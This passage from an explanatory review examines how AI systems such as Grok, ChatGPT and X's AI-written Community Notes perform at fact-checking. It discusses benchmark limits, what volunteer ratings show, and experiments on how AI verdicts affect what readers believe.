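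*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Grok's replies typically reached small audiences and rarely got beyond the person who asked. Most of the requests were in languages other than English, although English was the most common single language. The benchmarks available for testing Grok are mostly in English.

In one respect, the requests are closer to text-based benchmarks than published fact-checks are. Wack and Warren classed 89.8% of the answered requests as questions about whether a stated fact or event was true, and only 5% as questions about whether an image or video was authentic. About 80% of recent fact-checks concern claims that rely on some kind of media. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a user can ask "is this true?" about a statement that rests entirely on a misleading photo.

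### Claims that someone has already checked

People often ask about claims that fact-checkers have already checked. A system can look up the answers to these, but how well it does so is separate from how well it checks new claims. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on PolitiFact claims. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information".

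Without evidence, the standard models had a macro-F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised macro-F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page.

Part of GPT-4o's gain came from finding fact-checks that had already been published. In 46% of its responses, the version with search linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how search would help on the day a rumour appears. The researchers acknowledge that performance on new claims may be worse.

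They then gave the models a curated collection of summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.90. The researchers conclude that models can judge evidence well but are limited by access to the right information. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the first three results included the summary of the matching article for 96% of claims, so a model only had to recognise the claim and copy the rating. Testing whether models can judge evidence would require removing both the verdicts and the journalists' conclusions from the summaries.

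Looking up old verdicts is still useful. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The Global Disinformation Index got less favourable results in a test that used topics mainstream outlets had ignored.

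Chatbots can still get a claim wrong after a fact-check of it has been published, though. Also in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave its staff misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. The staff picked claims that were already causing trouble, so the results can't be turned into an error rate. The scores on leaked evidence in older datasets would not lead one to expect failures when the answer is already online.

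Chatbots' answers also change from day to day. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims about the sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and some gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A benchmark that asks each question once can't detect whether a system answers it correctly on some days and incorrectly on others.

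Wars are probably the hardest case, because the pictures are new and there is little reliable reporting to compare them with. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, fake footage of strikes and recycled pictures from other wars spread on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found Grok's verdicts on this material inaccurate and sometimes contradictory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in the 2026 conflict in the region, Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh.

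### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes are X's other way of checking posts. Volunteers propose a short note with sources, other volunteers rate it, and X shows the note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, but the volunteers' ratings still decide which notes appear.

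Within a year, AI was writing many of the Community Notes rated helpful on X. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, AI writers produced about 11% of these notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, X's own system, the Community Writer, was writing 52% of them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at X, so they are evaluating their own product, though they have published its code.

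Their figures for June show how a system deals with a feed in which few posts need a note. X sorts posts into feeds according to how many users have asked for a note or questioned the post. The widest feed takes in posts on a single sign of doubt. Over four weeks, the Community Writer handled it like this:

| Step | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the widest feed | 682,889 |
| Passed a model that predicts which posts will get a helpful note | 116,649 |
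| The system drafted a note | 76,787 |
| The draft passed automatic checks and went to the volunteers | 8,981 |
| The volunteers rated the note helpful, so X showed it | 946 |

About one post in 720 received a note through this route. The system takes some of the same posts from narrower feeds first, so its total output is larger. The automatic checks rejected 88% of the drafts, and the volunteers did not approve about 90% of the rest. A benchmark verdict corresponds roughly to the draft, which is the third of the five steps. If X had published every draft, it would have shown about 80 times as many notes as the volunteers approved.

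The filters also exclude some posts that need a note. The widest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note was rated helpful, but only 55.8% remained after the prediction model removed the unpromising ones. The model therefore dropped about a quarter of these posts before the system had written anything. Waiting for more requests gives the narrowest feed a much higher concentration of misleading posts, but it also causes delay. Half of the posts in that feed are more than ten hours old when they enter it, compared with about three hours for the widest.

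Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 15.6% had a note of any kind and 3.3% had one that readers could see. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. This is shorter than the average of 15.5 hours that Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, cite from earlier research, but the two figures count from different starting points. Grok answers faster than notes appear, but few people see its answers, while everyone who comes to a post after a note is displayed sees the note. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell 46% once a post had a note.

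Under its rules, X also displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading, so it showed none of the 2,981 notes in which volunteers confirmed that a questioned post was accurate. Most benchmarks reward a system equally for recognising true and false claims, but X would not display a note with a correct "supported" verdict.

The clearest comparison of AI notes with human ones is a field test by Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It worked in four steps:

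1. Grok searched the web and X for evidence on a post that users had flagged.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini decided whether the post needed a note. It judged 29.0% of the posts unlikely to mislead anyone and found too little evidence on another 6.9%.
3. For the rest, GPT-5 mini wrote a note.
4. Automatic checks tested the links, the length and the tone before submission.

The system published 1,614 notes, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X rated 13.07% of the AI notes "helpful", against 18.02% of the human notes. But on posts that had both, two thirds of the human notes came earlier, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and X's scoring gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

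Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. Volunteers in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. That difference is small, but it is notable that the AI notes did no worse than the human ones.

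These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was correct. The closest measure of accuracy is the "incorrect" tag, which volunteers can attach to a note they dislike. They used it about equally often for AI and human notes (24.0% and 22.6% of such ratings). They tagged AI notes "not needed" much more often than human notes (36.6% and 25.7%). Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the system took a joke or an opinion literally. FEVER-style benchmarks would not detect this problem because their annotators have already removed jokes and opinions.

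The AI notes did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, for which there are plenty of authoritative sources. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is understandable because the system had no tool for reverse image search or for detecting generated images.

X has also started using AI to draft notes that volunteers can improve. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes these Collaborative Notes. An experienced volunteer flags a post, a language model drafts a note, and others rate it and suggest changes, which the system can use to write a new version.

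All these arrangements depend on volunteers, and there may not be enough of them. Of the notes that had not reached a verdict in June, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that Miller and colleagues give as the effective minimum for "helpful" status. A working paper by Zhou and Hou, reported by Indicator, estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below that estimate. If people stop rating notes because they can ask a chatbot, faster AI writers won't get more notes displayed.

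### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers seem to use software more to sort claims than to judge them. Full Fact's tools search news, broadcasts and social media for claims worth checking and match them against claims the charity has already checked. This fits the arithmetic at the start of the section, because a mistaken alert takes up only a few moments of a fact-checker's time.

In interviews that Greta Warren and colleagues published in 2025, fact-checkers asked for explanations they could retrace, which lay out the steps of the reasoning, point to specific evidence, and show where the evidence is uncertain or missing. Of these, the FEVER and AVeriTeC scores reward only the evidence. Grok tends to mention unnamed reports, which would be of little use to a fact-checker who is responsible for a ruling.

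Researchers have often been vague about who would use their systems. In 2023 Schlichtkrull and two colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking to see what each proposed to do, for whom and to what end. Many left out at least one of these or proposed a method that didn't fit the goal, and few had evidence that their plan would work. Readers need to know the intended use to interpret a score and tell which errors would be serious, since a precision that is fine for alerting a journalist can be unacceptable for removing posts automatically.

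The research on X partly fills the gap because it studies real users. It also suggests that automated systems could be useful for confirming accurate claims that people doubt, as well as for finding false ones. Grok rated about half of the posts that people questioned as accurate, but fact-checkers publish few such verdicts. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts in a collection covering 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers and rated 73.7% of its claims true.

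### What a verdict does to readers

Even a correct verdict may not change what anyone believes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,159 people in the United States. (The same four researchers later ran the PolitiFact test.) Each participant saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and some saw or could choose to see fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

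ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines and bad at confirming true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 false headlines | 20 true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False | 18 | 4 |
| Unsure | 2 | 13 |
| True | 0 | 3 |

It caught 90% of the false headlines and wrongly rejected 20% of the true ones, which is slightly better than the illustrative system. With AVeriTeC's mix of claims, about 91% of its "false" verdicts would be correct.

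On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not measurably help readers tell true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and by 0.3 when they could choose whether to, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

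The averages hide effects in both directions, and two were harmful:

- When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points.
- When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points.

The second result rests on only two headlines, so it needs confirming. If it holds, "not enough information" is less cautious than it seems, because readers may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that the story could be true.

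The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, which helps to explain why its fact-checks didn't work. A test that rewarded catching false claims would have ranked it highly without measuring how well it confirmed true ones, which mattered most to these readers.

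ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and it answered without searching the web. Later chatbots seem to give definite verdicts more often. Grok, for example, rated as "true" 40.0% of the posts it answered. Newer systems also had better results in an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, where fact-checks by language models made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This fits with the higher agreement between these models and fact-checkers, although the two experiments also used different posts and wording.

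Knowing that AI helped with a fact-check doesn't seem to put readers off. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,978 people in total, in which fact-checks labelled as AI-assisted still helped people tell true from false. The benefit depends on the system's accuracy, because readers who trust a fact-check will also follow it when it is wrong.

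Warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked headlines seem more accurate in an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), cited by Wack and Warren. On X, only 3.3% of questioned posts have notes, so nearly every post is unmarked. A system's coverage could therefore change what people believe about posts it never checked. Benchmarks don't measure coverage because they supply every claim.

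In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's. On X, the people who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. But users from both parties mostly asked about posts by Republicans, which both chatbots rated inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats.
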